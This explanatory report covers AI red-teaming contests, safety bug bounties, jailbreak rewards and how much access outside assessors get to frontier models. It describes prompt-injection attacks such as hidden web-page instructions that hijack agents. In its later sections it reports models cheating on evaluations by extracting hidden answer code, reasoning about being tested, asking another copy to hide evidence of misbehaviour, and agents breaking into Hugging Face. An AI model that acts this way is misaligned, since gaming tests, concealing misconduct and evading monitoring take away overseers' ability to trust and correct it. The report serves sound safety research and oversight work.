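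None of these rates measures how often people come to harm. Entrants in Gray Swan's prompt injection contest could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which a real attacker would usually have to guess. The organizers also asked developers to switch off the extra filters that some put around their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks that get one chance to influence the agent. An attacker who could adapt over several exchanges might do better. Even a low rate can matter to a company whose agents read thousands of outside messages a day, but the company would also need to know how many of those messages are attacks to estimate the damage.

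Competitions award prizes for failures that entrants can demonstrate before the closing date. Entrants can't show in three weeks how relying on a chatbot for company for a year affects people. Twitter's contest did address a social harm, but entrants could measure it by running a batch of photos through a model. Researchers need to follow people over time to study harms that depend on how those people change.

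### Entrants compared with a developer's own testers

Gray Swan, which sells testing to developers, says that large public contests give "signal that internal testing alone often misses". Its account of the spring contest doesn't compare the entrants' results with those of company staff. Twitter's contest supports the claim for kinds of bias that the company's staff hadn't studied.

Automated testers may now be better than a crowd at attacking a known target. OpenAI trained an AI model called GPT-Red to find prompt injection weaknesses. On a copy of the Gray Swan contest, it succeeded in 84% of the scenarios it hadn't seen in training, while human entrants had succeeded in only a small share, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). The target was GPT-5.1, an older model. OpenAI also trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as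 it used for some of its largest training jobs of that kind, and the human entrants had 12 other models to attack. People had also written the scenarios. An automated attacker can search a scenario thoroughly, but a company still needs someone to come up with ideas such as the photo of an elderly person or the question about legal advice.

OpenAI now trains its models on GPT-Red's attacks, and says that 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the model was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, it may do worse against people who try something else.

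### Turning attacks into tests, and who controls them

A contest produces thousands of attacks that worked at least once, and organizers can use them to test later models. Gray Swan's researchers built a test suite from the spring contest by filtering the successful attacks with a stricter AI judge and then taking up to five for each combination of model and scenario. They ran the resulting 4,700 attacks on 19 models, some of which hadn't been in the contest. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios when researchers tried one attack per scenario, and most models failed in nearly all scenarios when they tried ten.

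A suite like this contains more of the attacks that were easy to find. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks from the prompt injection contest had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, so a strong model can resist most of the suite and still be vulnerable to a skilled attacker. Those 44 attacks worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, but none of the attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A few successful attacks on the strongest model are therefore more useful for finding transferable flaws than hundreds on the weakest.

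Developers can also train on the attacks, but a model that learns to resist them will pass a test made of the same attacks, even if slightly different ones still work. Publishing the attacks causes the same problem and also gives them to criminals. To limit both problems, Gray Swan planned to keep the leaderboard for its spring 2025 suite private and update it through later contests, though it also planned to release the test cases.

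The best data went mostly to those who paid for a contest or had models in it. Sponsoring developers received all the attacks from the spring contest, and the published results left seven models anonymous at their developers' request. After the prompt injection contest, each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open ones. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received all the attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says the center will use the data to improve its own security measurements. Everyone else can download the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen that didn't work on any closed model, or ask Gray Swan to run the full suite for them.

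This makes the ranking hard for independent researchers to check. There is some reason to check it, because Anthropic proposed the prompt injection contest, advised on its design and commented on the paper, and Anthropic's models did best. The hidden names and automatic judging make favoritism less likely, and the two government institutes have the data needed to detect it, but university researchers can't repeat the analysis. Microsoft published the data from its contest, as *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes, so anyone can use those attacks to test a defense or to look for ways around it.

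Gray Swan has kept running new rounds because old attacks become less useful. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection AI, lists five rounds between the start of 2026 and August. On October 20, Gray Swan opened its largest contest yet, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection. This contest uses the software that runs agents in real products, so its results should be more informative about those products than those of earlier rounds.

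Fewer people may be able to win contests that target AI agents. In 2024 the best entrant on Gray Swan's site was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at persuading models to break their rules, and even the strongest chatbots usually did so within about a day. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said the pool of people able and willing to do it had shrunk. If success rates fall in later contests, organizers will have to work out whether the models have improved or the best attackers have stopped entering.

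## What standing bounty programs pay for

A company's own bounty program can stay open for years and cover new products as they appear, whereas a competition ends on a fixed date. Some bounty programs pay for security vulnerabilities and others for safety flaws.

Security bounties are older and can pay much more. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its maximum reward for an exceptional security finding to $172,000 including bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). OpenAI's public safety bounty opened in March 2026 with a top reward of $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The table compares the main safety bounties and includes one developer that has none.

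| Program | What earns a reward | Top reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, ways around its account controls | $7,500 | The public |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty Program | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $50,000 | Vetted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty Program | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $35,000 | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement |
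| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | AI products that act against their users or leak private data, and theft of models | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | The public |
| xAI | Nothing, as of July 2025 | None | Nobody |

Google bases its rewards on the product as well as the flaw. An attack that changes a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product and up to $15,000 in a standard one, SecurityWeek reported. Google pays nothing for reports of harmful content, which it tells people to submit through the product itself, according to Briefly's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Quinn notes in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* that Microsoft has also extended its bounties to AI. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, found no such bounty at xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu, and found that Meta's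 covered only privacy and security.

Under its 2024 rules, OpenAI paid nothing for reports of most problems with model behavior, though it promised a safe harbor to people who studied them. Its 2026 program pays for reports of some of these problems, mainly ones that involve agents. For example, a bounty hunter could report that text on a web page makes OpenAI's browser agent send the user's private files to a stranger. The program also pays for some findings that protect OpenAI more than its users, such as ways to extract proprietary information about how its models reason or ways for a banned user to get back in.

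OpenAI (2026) says it may also reward flaws outside its list if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A flaw that only retraining could fix might not qualify. For example, if a chatbot gradually encouraged lonely users to stop seeing their friends, a researcher could document the harm but would struggle to propose a discrete fix.

### What hunters may publish

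Anthropic's two bounties have different rules on what hunters may disclose. In the security bounty, Anthropic asks hunters to wait for written confirmation before they publish, but says they are free to report similar vulnerabilities to other organizations and that it will never try to stop them. In the safety bounty, hunters may say that the program exists and that they take part in it. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), they need express permission to disclose any jailbreak outside the program, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

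Suppose a participant finds that a jailbreak for Claude also works on ChatGPT. The safety bounty's rules would require her to get Anthropic's consent before telling OpenAI. If she had instead found an ordinary software flaw that affected both companies, the security bounty's rules would let her warn OpenAI without asking.

OpenAI's biology bounties are at least as strict. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) puts all prompts, outputs, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's public bounty for safety issues follows the rules of its security bounty, with some additions. Hypertext reported that in 2023 those rules didn't allow hunters to disclose what they found, though OpenAI may have changed them since.

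Developers have a good reason to keep a working jailbreak for biological weapons secret, but a weaker one to control what a participant tells another developer's safety team, which could use the information to fix its own model. A company could let participants report transferable flaws to a short list of developers and government institutes while still protecting the public.

### The rising price of a universal jailbreak

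Both companies have raised their top rewards for universal jailbreaks, but the task has changed too.

| Announced | Developer | Top reward | What a hunter had to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic | $15,000 | An unreleased safeguard, on high-risk subjects including weapons |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | $25,000 | An unreleased safeguard, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
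| August 2025 | OpenAI | $25,000 | GPT-5, with one prompt that answered ten biological and chemical questions |
| By March 2026 | Anthropic | $35,000 | The safeguards on its latest public model, on biological questions |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | $25,000 | GPT-5.5 in one desktop product, with one prompt that answered five biological questions |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | $50,000 | GPT-5.6 or GPT-5.5, on a set biological challenge |

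Before August 2024, Anthropic ran an invitation-only bounty for safety issues in its released models. That month, it offered participants early access to a safeguard it had not yet deployed. It invited the same researchers back in 2025 while preparing stricter protections for more capable models. Its current program runs continuously and gives participants free access to a copy of the live system. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI also moved from short campaigns to a continuing private program and doubled the reward (OpenAI, 2026).

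Comparing what companies offer hunters requires looking at the payment rules as well as the maximums. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. In its earlier campaigns, OpenAI offered the full $25,000 only to the first person to succeed, with smaller awards at its discretion. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions with several jailbreaks, but the GPT-5.5 version dropped that prize. A hunter who expects to be second may therefore prefer a program with a lower maximum that can be paid more than once.

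Higher rewards also don't prove that safeguards have improved. A company might raise its offer because nobody has won, because jailbreaking a stronger model would do more damage, or because a competitor pays more. OpenAI didn't say in its July announcement whether anyone had won the $25,000. Doubling that prize drew in many more hunters in the entry model, but OpenAI chooses who can enter, so it would also have to accept more people to get the same effect.

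A jailbreak in 2026 cost Anthropic far more than any of these rewards. It led the US government to put export controls on the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on June 12 (Poireault, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until July 1 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

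Anthropic then opened another HackerOne program, for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for jailbreak severity. According to Quartz (2026), the scale would rate a jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could weaponize it and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic wants developers and governments to discuss jailbreaks in the same terms. If developers tied their rewards to such a scale, hunters would have a better idea of what a finding was worth.

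### Anthropic's classifier bounty and public demonstration

Anthropic published more about its early tests than companies usually reveal about bounties. The tests targeted its Constitutional Classifiers, AI filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to JikGuard's *Anthropic offers $20,000 to whoever can jailbreak its new AI safety system*. They could win $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one.

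Anthropic acknowledged that this prototype refused too many harmless questions. Any filter can block more attacks by blocking more of everything, so the result is weak evidence of how well a filter that customers would tolerate would work. It also doesn't rule out rare universal jailbreaks. If similar participants found them at a steady rate of one per 1,000 hours, there would still be a 5% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours.

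One $15,000 prize spread over 3,000 hours of work comes to $5 an hour, so many participants probably had reasons other than money to take part, such as interest in the problem or the chance to work with Anthropic.

Anthropic next invited the public to attack a demonstration with eight levels. It offered $10,000 to the first participant to pass them all with different jailbreaks and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal one. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the system. Four teams passed all eight levels. One used a universal jailbreak, one used what HackerOne called a "borderline-universal" jailbreak, and two used several jailbreaks. Anthropic paid them $55,000, $25,000 more than the two advertised prizes combined.

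Only a few participants got past the filter, so it made the task hard. But a universal jailbreak existed, and Anthropic learned of it only after letting more people try. The two tests used different questions and rules, so comparing them can't show whether the public did better because more people took part, because of their ideas, or because the target was easier.

### Six rewards in OpenAI's safety bounty

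OpenAI's public safety bounty has produced far fewer results, at least in its first months. OpenAI announced it on March 25, 2026, although Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* gives March 26. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June, dates its start to July 2025. That date may refer to an earlier private program, because OpenAI had already run invitation-only bounties for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

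According to the critique, the program had rewarded only six vulnerabilities, and its rewards over the previous three months averaged $250. Quinn's article, which reported two rewards averaging $500 a few days after the launch, supports the low count. The two averages are consistent if those first two rewards had dropped out of the three-month window by June. Since $250 was also the minimum, the other four rewards would each have been $250, and OpenAI would have spent $2,000 in total.

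Quinn reported 417 rewards in OpenAI's security bounty over almost three years. That is about 12 a month, compared with about two a month for the safety bounty. The security program also started faster, with 14 rewards averaging $1,287.50 listed a day after its announcement, according to Fortune (2023).

According to the critique, the most likely explanation for the low number is that the products are robust. Entrants in the late 2025 prompt injection contest broke every model they attacked, which makes it hard to believe that few flaws exist. But many of their successful attacks failed when researchers tried them again. So OpenAI's products could be fairly robust against attacks that work reliably and still have many flaws that appear only occasionally.

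The program may also attract few hunters. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of winning $7,500 would win $750 on average, less than the $1,500 search cost in the entry model. Google offers up to $20,000 when a hunter takes over one of its main AI products, so a skilled person has a reason to start there. Other people may not know the bounty exists, so the critique suggests advertising it inside the chatbot, where users who stumble on a flaw would see it.

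Or hunters may be finding flaws that OpenAI doesn't pay for. The program excludes jailbreaks, and it accepts reports of agent behavior outside the listed categories only if the harm is plausible and material. To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need to know how many people searched, how many reports they sent and why OpenAI rejected them. Hundreds of out-of-scope reports would point to narrow scope, and very few reports of any kind would suggest that few people were looking. If experienced hunters had spent thousands of hours searching and sent almost nothing, that would be better evidence of robust products. According to the critique, OpenAI publishes no record of what it accepts or rejects.

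Anthropic's first classifier test, which found no universal jailbreak, is more informative than OpenAI's six payments because Anthropic said how many people searched and for how long. Google's totals, like OpenAI's, lack this information. By the time Google revised its AI bounty in 2025, it had paid more than $430,000 for AI vulnerabilities, according to VPNHub. That sum could represent about 20 flaws at the top rate or hundreds of small ones, and it doesn't show how many Google fixed. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that all its programs together paid more than 700 researchers a total of over $17 million that year, but a larger total can mean more flaws, better researchers or higher rewards.

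### The 50% rule

According to its announcement, OpenAI pays for reports of hijacked agents only if the attack works at least half the time. This threshold applies to prompt injection and data theft by a third party, not to every flaw. According to the forum critique, the program's detailed rules also allow "partial or probabilistic exploits" with a high impact if the hunter can show that the result wasn't a fluke. Such an attack that works once in 100 attempts therefore falls below the announced threshold, though a hunter might persuade OpenAI to make an exception.

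Such a flaw can still be dangerous. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tries 200 times will succeed at least once with a probability of:

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

In practice, the attempts may not be independent, and the company may notice and block someone who keeps trying. But an attacker can use the flaws covered by the 50% rule against many victims without targeting any one of them repeatedly. For example, an attacker could put hidden instructions on a popular web page and wait for agents to read it. If 10,000 agents do, a 1% success rate means about 100 hijacked agents.

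A developer could reasonably defend the threshold, though OpenAI's announcement gives no reason for it. An engineer needs five attempts to have at least a 95% chance of seeing a flaw that appears half the time, and 299 for one that appears once in 100 attempts. Checking a repair then takes a similar number of clean attempts. A hunter who tries thousands of slightly different prompts will also get a few bad results by chance, and each could become a report that nobody can confirm.

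A developer can automate many of those attempts, especially for an agent, because software can check whether the agent sent a file or deleted an email. The developer could ask the hunter for a log of every attempt, including failures, then rerun the attack a few hundred times and base the reward on both the success rate and the possible harm. This would cost more than using a 50% cutoff, but that cutoff excludes too many attacks that could cause severe harm. At least one developer already tracks failures near 1%, since Anthropic measured its success after the Fable 5 incident by a new filter blocking the jailbreak in over 99% of cases.

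Even the 50% rule is inexact, because the announcement doesn't specify how many attempts count. If the test were ten attempts, an attack that truly works half the time would succeed fewer than five times, and so fail, about 38% of the time, while an attack that works only 30% of the time would pass about 15% of the time. A hunter whose attack is close to the threshold could win or lose the reward by chance.

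### Reports written by AI

In 2026, rules that demand better evidence also help programs screen reports, because AI tools can write a plausible vulnerability report in seconds. In January the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided to end their bounty. They had received seven AI-generated submissions within 16 hours, according to ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026).

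In March, Google began to require stronger proof for some reports to its open-source software bounty, after receiving many that described invented ways to trigger a bug or bugs with little effect on security. Google's statement asked for "higher-quality proof", though the headline of CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) suggests a ban on AI. The stricter rules evidently weren't enough, and on October 1 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through that bounty, saying that the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid.

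Google has frozen only part of its open-source bug bounty program. It still accepts reports of supply-chain flaws, which let attackers tamper with software before it reaches users, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026). It directs researchers to its other bounties and has promised an update in early 2027. Intel suspended a bounty that paid up to $100,000 per flaw but hasn't confirmed that AI-written reports were the reason, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*.

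Some of the extra reports are valid. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, points out that Google had spent months promoting AI tools that find real vulnerabilities. Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its monthly update in March 2026 and 966 in September, according to TechRadar, which links the rise to Microsoft's use of Anthropic's Mythos model. Rejecting every AI-written report would therefore mean losing good findings, but a company may need many more engineers to read them all.

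Anthropic's security bounty requires hunters to validate their findings and include a working demonstration, and may close theoretical reports written by AI. OpenAI now multiplies the reward for a high-quality report, because a reliable demonstration helps its engineers isolate the fault. It also pays loyalty bonuses. OpenAI's approach gives hunters a reason to spend longer on each report, but submitting is free, so it doesn't stop someone from sending hundreds of bad ones.

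Safety reports could be even harder to sort. An engineer can check a software bug by running a demonstration, but checking a jailbreak for biological weapons may take a biologist who can tell a dangerous answer from plausible nonsense. Anthropic and OpenAI limit this burden by admitting only selected applicants to their biology bounties, but this shuts out people without a record in the field, such as a chemistry teacher or a translator with an idea the experts haven't tried. The forum critique proposes a trial environment without sensitive questions, where newcomers could show how they work before a company admits them.

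## How much access contracted assessors get, and what it lets them find

Bounty hunters mostly attack the parts of a system that a customer could use. Outside assessors contracted by the developer often see more of the system, and each additional kind of access lets them answer different questions. The table uses the example of a biologist who wants to know whether a new model could help someone make a dangerous virus.

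| Access | A question she can now answer | A question that stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Does the product refuse a customer who asks for help? | Could the model help someone who got past the refusal? |
| Interface without safeguards | How good is the help when nothing blocks it? | If the help is poor, does the model lack the knowledge or is it holding back? |
| Raw reasoning text | Did the model write that it was in a test, or plan a poor answer? | Does the written reasoning match what produced the answer? |
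| Fine-tuning | Does a little extra training bring out knowledge the model hadn't shown? | Which unusual questions would bring it out without extra training? |
| Weights and internal activations | Can a search guided by the model's internal workings find such questions? | Why did the model learn this, and who will be able to use it? |
| Documents and staff | Did the developer train the model on virology papers it had meant to remove? | Did the developer leave anything out of what it handed over? |

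Switching off the filters around a model doesn't remove the refusals it learned in training. To test without those refusals, assessors need the developer to supply a separate "helpful-only" version.

Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples the tester picks. It matters because safety training can be easy to undo. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training.

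Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing an input. Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If she can only query the chatbot, she can compare its answers to conservative and liberal users. Access to activations also lets her check whether a simple classifier can tell from them which kind of user the chatbot is talking to. Casper and his co-authors argue that if the classifier can't, that is stronger evidence that the model won't pander. It isn't proof, because the classifier may be too simple.

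Some interfaces also show the probability that a model gives to each possible next word. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes estimates more accurate. If a model answers "yes" to a question 1% of the time, a tester who sees only the answers needs about 1,500 attempts to measure that rate to within half a percentage point, while a tester who sees the probabilities can read it from one attempt. This works less well when the model reasons at length before answering, because its reasoning varies from run to run.

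Access to documents and staff is better treated as a separate kind of access than as a level above access to the weights, because an assessor can have either one without the other. Anyone can download an open model's weights and still not know what its developer trained it on.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers should give assessors "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. The lowest, black-box access with minimal information, might suit a minor update. The middle level adds partial access to the model's internals and more detailed information. The highest, with full access to the internals and comprehensive information, might suit a model whose release depends on the assessors' results.

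### Whether queries are enough

Casper and colleagues argue that querying a model can reveal failures but can't prove there are none. Suppose an assessor sends 10,000 typical questions and sees no dangerous answers. The true rate could still be as high as 0.03% (at 95% confidence), which is about 300 dangerous answers a day in a product that answers a million questions a day. That limit applies only to questions like the ones she sent, so she may miss a failure that occurs only when a question contains a particular phrase.

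Black-box testers also can't tell whether the model or its filters stopped an attack. Testers with white-box access can calculate which changes to an input bring the model closer to failing, so they can search far more efficiently. Researchers first developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way on an open model.

The paper surveys techniques, so it doesn't compare two audits of the same system. Three of its authors worked at Apollo Research, which assesses models for developers and would benefit from better access. But Charnock and co-authors, including Casper, cite later experiments in which attacks on a model's internals revealed capabilities that queries had missed.

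In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), mathbabe, whose company does black-box audits, disagrees and dismisses the argument as academics writing about work that mostly happens outside universities. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and describes its advantages. Testers can repeat queries easily, use the same method on any kind of model, and observe how the system would behave in practice.

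The two sides are partly talking about different faults. The student who compared a chatbot's advice about applicants with different names needed only its answers, because the harm was in those answers. Answers to queries are much weaker evidence that a model has no rare or hidden faults, especially if the model can recognize a test and behave differently during it. METR (2026) saw OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment while it was being evaluated.

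### What assessors found before release

In 2025 Apollo Research and AISI had a week or less to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Apollo found low rates of deception but was concerned that the model might have recognized the tests. When Anthropic released the model, it was still unclear whether the model was honest or had behaved well because it was being observed. More information from Anthropic, such as full transcripts of its own tests, might have helped Apollo find out.

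SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had access to two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2 to 9, 2026. OpenAI turned off its biology filters but left the models' trained refusals in place. SecureBio (2026) found that the later version outscored every human expert on a test of practical virology. But it refused so often on a set of protein-design tasks that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the remaining attempts. Three scientists also spent about 22 hours questioning the models. They didn't systematically test whether jailbreaks would overcome the refusals, so SecureBio couldn't say whether the safeguards would stop a determined user.

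For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also gave SecureBio a helpful-only version, which OpenAI calls "railfree". One task tested whether the model could design genetic sequences that get past the screening DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. The release version refused. The railfree version got the highest score SecureBio had recorded and beat a commercial screening program on most attempts, although the method would be inconvenient for a criminal to use, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio would have learned nothing about this ability from the release version's refusal alone.

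OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of organizations on June 26. SecureBio then tested the biology safeguards and found that they refused 66% of high-risk requests, while the best systems refuse over 90%. SecureBio doesn't say in its summary whether OpenAI changed anything in response. The staged release at least gave OpenAI time to make changes, and OpenAI says that before general release it tested the models and safeguards more extensively than it ever had.

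SecureBio had even less time with the next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that SecureBio agreed to five business days, got four, and reduced the scope of its assessment. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that assessors often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. With so little time, they mostly have to run existing tests, and can't build new ones or find out why a test failed.

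OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of resistance to prompt injection that OpenAI ran with Gray Swan. This arrangement differed from SecureBio's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, for which SecureBio chose its own methods and published its own report.

### When more access didn't settle the question

METR also assessed GPT-5.6 Sol before release. OpenAI gave it the final model, a railfree version, the raw reasoning text and written answers to questions about risk. METR tried to measure how long a task the model could complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a person. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating.

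| How METR counted cheating | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR didn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that the model couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. This conclusion gave OpenAI no reason to delay the limited release, which came on the day METR published. Access to the weights wouldn't have fixed the measurement, because the problem was with the test tasks and how to score them.

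Other questions did depend on access. OpenAI told METR about incidents during its own use of the model, including attempts by the model to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehavior. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared them. But if a later model showed fewer such problems, METR wouldn't know whether that model behaved better or had learned to avoid detection. METR said that settling this takes deep access to the company's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release evaluation doesn't provide.

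METR had already tried a broader assessment from February 16 to March 16, 2026, when it examined the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes access to each company's most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information, such as how they used the models. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human knowing. Tests of a public product couldn't have supported that conclusion, because it depends on what agents can reach inside the company and who is watching them. The assessment wasn't tied to a release, so it didn't have to meet a launch date and couldn't delay one.

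### Refused requests and unpublished findings

Developers decide who gets access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that assessors rarely get it more than a few weeks before launch, although the UK and US government institutes have had deeper access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If a developer turns an assessor down, there is no report to read. Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments but doesn't name the assessors, so nobody else can ask them what they were able to test.

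Contracts can also keep findings private. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, and that the informal understanding was that the teams would check only for confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat its work as formal oversight that the public could rely on. Neal &amp; Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on its assessment of the four companies, says the assessment also included a private report for each one.

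Published cases are a poor basis for estimating how often assessors find serious problems, because a developer that expects bad results can refuse access, and one that gets them may be able to prevent their publication. Developers could make the record more informative without revealing secrets by listing every assessor who asked for access, what each one received and for how long. METR's report on the four companies makes the record somewhat more informative by stating that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

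### Why developers limit access

Developers are cautious about giving assessors access mainly because someone could steal the weights, pass secrets to a rival or misuse dangerous information, and because every assessment takes up staff time.

Technical safeguards do the most to prevent model theft. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed that developers keep models on their own servers and let people work with them through a controlled interface, rather than giving out copies. Casper and colleagues apply the idea to audits. An assessor could send programs that examine or alter the model's internal workings and receive the results without being able to copy the weights. In another version, the assessor builds tests on a mock model that she can inspect completely, and the developer then runs those tests on the real model.

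Even with these interfaces, someone who sees enough detailed output may be able to work out a model's size or reconstruct some of its weights. Developers therefore have grounds to refuse some requests, and Casper's group wants a process for settling disputes over them. More secure tools exist, such as sealed computing environments that let an assessor test a model without seeing it, but Charnock and his co-authors say these need to be more efficient for large models and easier to operate. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) described balancing useful access with protection as an unsolved problem.

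Leaks to rivals are harder to prevent by technical means, because an assessor who works for several companies may remember a useful idea from one while talking to another. Companies can use non-disclosure agreements, limit each assessor to the documents the job requires, or have assessors read sensitive files on site. Other industries manage similar risks. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Casper and his co-authors add that employees may be a greater risk than assessors, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. But they doubt that a company could enforce secrecy on an assessor as effectively as on its own staff without new legal arrangements.

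A secure environment does little to contain dangerous knowledge, because an assessor can log out and still remember what she learned from a helpful-only model. The developer therefore has to choose trustworthy people, record what they do, and restrict the most sensitive tests to organizations with strong security.

Security measures also take up staff time, because employees have to set up accounts, supervise visits and check what leaves the building. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a single contact person for each assessment, which would save time on negotiation but wouldn't resolve the conflict with launch dates. Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release, so an assessor who starts 20 business days early may test a version that nobody will use. The assessor could build and debug the tests on an early version, then rerun them on the final one in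 only a few days.

Charnock's group thinks the benefits of wider access might outweigh these drawbacks, partly because companies already agree to assessments that no law requires. This is weak evidence, because those assessments have mostly been short and limited in access, and companies that accept them might still refuse a month of testing with full access to a model's internals.

### Access programs for academics

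University researchers can sometimes get access without a contract for a particular assessment. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which had an access program for academics and people at government or civil society institutions. Such programs let social scientists and ethicists study a model they couldn't afford to build, while the developer keeps control of it. The paper also raises the worry that these programs could entrench existing inequalities among researchers. Personal connections may have the same effect, given the earlier complaint that it helped to know someone at OpenAI.

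Some developers also give away credits, which pay for queries. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given METR access and credits for its research, though METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments. Credits help with questions that take thousands of queries to answer, such as how often a chatbot gives biased advice, but they don't by themselves let assessors see anything that a paying customer can't.

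Academics also need access for longer than assessors do. An assessor's report is most useful before the launch, while a university study may take a year to run and publish. By the time other researchers want to repeat the study, the developer may have replaced the model. Keeping old versions available to researchers would help, and carry less security risk than giving them access to the newest model, because customers have already used the old ones.

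## Assessors working inside the laboratories

An assessor who tests a model remotely sees only what the developer sends her. At the developer's offices, she can also ask an engineer why part of a log is missing, or learn that a file came from a different test than she had assumed. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let outside researchers work at its offices on an incident investigation and a planned test of its monitoring. The two projects overlapped by about two weeks, and METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, took part in each.

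### Six days on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI brought in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood to study how the agents had behaved. They published their findings on August 26 in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

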